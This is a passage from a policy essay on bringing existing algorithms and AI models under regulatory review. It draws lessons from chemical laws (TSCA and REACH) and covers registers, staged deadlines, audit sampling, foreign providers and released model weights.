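Congress did almost the opposite with chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before making a new chemical, but it let about 62,000 existing ones stay on sale without review. The agency could order tests only if it had evidence of a possible risk or of very wide exposure, and the tests were often the only way to get that evidence. In the law's first thirty years, the agency required testing of about 200 existing chemicals and restricted five. One of those restrictions was a ban on asbestos, but a court overturned most of it in 1991.

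Congress reformed the law in 2016 and had the agency first find out which chemicals companies still used. Of the 86,228 on the official list, only 40,655 had been in commerce during the previous ten years or so, which cut the backlog by more than half before the agency examined any chemicals. The law also required the agency to have at least 20 full evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way by the end of 2019, each lasting about three years. At that rate, evaluating all the active chemicals would take about 6,000 years, so the law relies on the agency choosing the right ones for evaluation.

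The EU's chemicals law, REACH, made companies do most of the work. From 2007, anyone making or importing at least a tonne of a substance a year had to register it with data on its hazards, or stop selling it. Companies with existing substances first sent in a brief notice in 2008, which gave them extra time to register and put firms with the same substance in touch so they could share the cost of tests.

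The full files were due in stages. Companies had until November 2010 for substances they handled in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year, until May 2013 for 100 tonnes, and until May 2018 for one tonne. Tonnage is a crude measure of danger, so the EU put known carcinogens and some other hazardous substances in the first group even in much smaller quantities.

By the last deadline, eleven years after the law took effect, companies had registered about 21,500 substances. The American law had not come close to that in forty years. But the files were often poor. In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency asked for more information after about three-quarters of its detailed checks, though it had chosen files that looked weak. The EU then raised the share of files the agency must check from 5% to 20%. A staged deadline will get owners to file something, but a regulator still needs enough staff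 to send the bad files back.

### An order of work

Suppose a central body finds 10,000 algorithms in use and can carry out 440 examinations a year, the output of the 60 examiners in the earlier estimate. Reviewing them all would take

10,000 / 440 ≈ 22.7 years.

At 440 reviews a year, examining the 500 algorithms with the widest effect would take less than fourteen months. If new algorithms took up half of the examiners' time, the two figures would double to about 45 years and just over two years.

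Owners would retire some old systems before the examiners reached them. If they retired 8% of those still waiting each year, the examiners would finish the rest in about 13 years. But owners would replace most of the retired systems, and the replacements would join the queue for new algorithms. A full review is therefore a bad plan on almost any assumptions, but an ordinary agency could easily carry out a selective one.

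The regulator needs a list of the algorithms in use before it can choose which to examine. The law should set a date by which owners must list every algorithm they use to make or shape decisions about people, and give examples that make clear whether a spreadsheet counts. After that date, using an unlisted algorithm would be an offence, and the regulator would not have to prove that it had harmed anyone. An owner who listed a system late but voluntarily might not be fined.

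Each entry would name one person with the authority to switch the algorithm off. Otherwise, a city department and its supplier could each say the other was responsible. The named person would then file a one- or two-page description of the algorithm's purpose, any quantity it maximises, how many people it affects, when it was last changed, and whether the code, training data and test results still exist.

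The owner should lodge a hash of the current version at the same time. An exemption that lasts until the system changes is hard to enforce if nobody knows what the system looked like when the exemption began. An inspector in 2031 could use the hash to confirm that a copy of the 2027 version is genuine, then compare it with the version in use.

Descriptions take little time to process. If checking one for gaps took half a day, 10,000 would take 5,000 working days, or a year's work for about 23 people. The body could spread the work by staging the deadlines, as REACH did. Algorithms that affect more than a million people a year might come first, then those that affect more than 10,000, then the rest. Programs that decide about bail, benefits, medical treatment or custody of children would go in the first group however many people they affected.

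The regulator would next select which algorithms to examine. Dutch ministries follow much the same sequence up to this point, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025). They list their algorithms, decide which belong in the register, and give priority to high-risk AI systems. A regulator should not rely wholly on owners' ratings, because an owner who wants to avoid an examination will report a small effect. The regulator might choose 450 algorithms by their reach and the seriousness of their decisions, and draw 50 at random from the other 9,550. If many of the 50 turned out to matter more than their owners had said, the regulator would know that its selection was unsound.

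Examiners would assess an algorithm already in use the same way as a new one, but with the advantage of having its record. They could look at what happened to the people it made decisions about instead of trying to predict it.

The last step is a deadline for acting on the result, and the law has to specify what happens if someone misses it. If an owner does not file, the algorithm should go out of use, as an unregistered chemical does. It is less clear what should happen if the regulator's verdict is late. Letting the algorithm keep running would reward owners who drag out the process, as some drug makers did. Stopping it would punish the owner for the regulator's delay, and might leave pensioners without payments while the program that calculates them awaits review. The law could reasonably let such systems keep running, but only for a fixed period and only if the owner has staff who can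 take over the most serious cases by hand.

### Missing owners, foreign services and released weights

Some old algorithms will have no obvious owner. The supplier may have gone bankrupt, the programmer may have retired, and the office may have kept only the working program. The simplest rule is that whoever relies on an algorithm is responsible for it. The AI Act already calls such an organisation a "deployer", meaning a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, whoever built it (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the law).

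The deployer can test a program even if it cannot read the code. It could pick 1,000 past decisions at random and have experienced staff make each one again from the original papers, without seeing the program's answer. If the program had got 30 wrong, the error rate would be about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% to 4%. Staff could then look for what the 30 errors had in common. If the rule were as simple as Robodebt's, they would probably work out the formula within a week.

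This is less reliable for a trained model whose training data is gone. Examiners could measure its errors, but they could not easily trace an error to its cause or retrain the model to remove it. If the model makes important decisions, it is better to set a date for replacing it. The Dutch police already intend to replace iTrechter, and a regulator could make such replacements mandatory.

Foreign services usually have an owner, but the owner may ignore the regulator. On paper, the AI Act applies to providers outside the EU that put systems on its market, and to some whose systems run elsewhere if people in the EU use the output. A foreign provider can appoint an authorised representative in the EU to carry out its duties, which gives officials a contact there.

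A provider with no staff or money in the country may not bother to submit its algorithm. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek how its chatbot used Italians' personal data. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. A regulator can put pressure on such a service through app stores, payment firms and business customers that have local offices. This works quite well against commercial apps but badly against free websites.

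The Italian order also did not affect DeepSeek's models. The company had published the weights of its R1 model, so an Italian programmer could still download them and run the model on her own computers without sending DeepSeek any data.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them. The AI Act defines a recall as a measure to get a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled, and the publisher of a downloadable model can't do any of these to a copy on someone else's computer. Removing the original page achieves little because other users can upload copies, as they did after the company Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024.

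A law that required the owners of all existing models to lodge or withdraw them would therefore fail for the models easiest to obtain. A regulator can still download their weights itself, without anyone's permission and without adding to the risk of theft. It could examine the most popular released models once, publish its findings, and ask the main download sites to show them beside the files. Those sites already display hashes, so a user could check that her copy was the one the regulator had examined, though a modified copy would not match.

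The duties would then have to fall on the people who use released models. The AI Act partly takes this approach. It exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences unless somebody puts them into service as high-risk systems. A company that builds a tenant-screening program on a downloaded model must therefore meet the same requirements as one that trained its own. Someone who privately uses the model to write fraudulent emails will not register it, and a regulator cannot bring that copy in.
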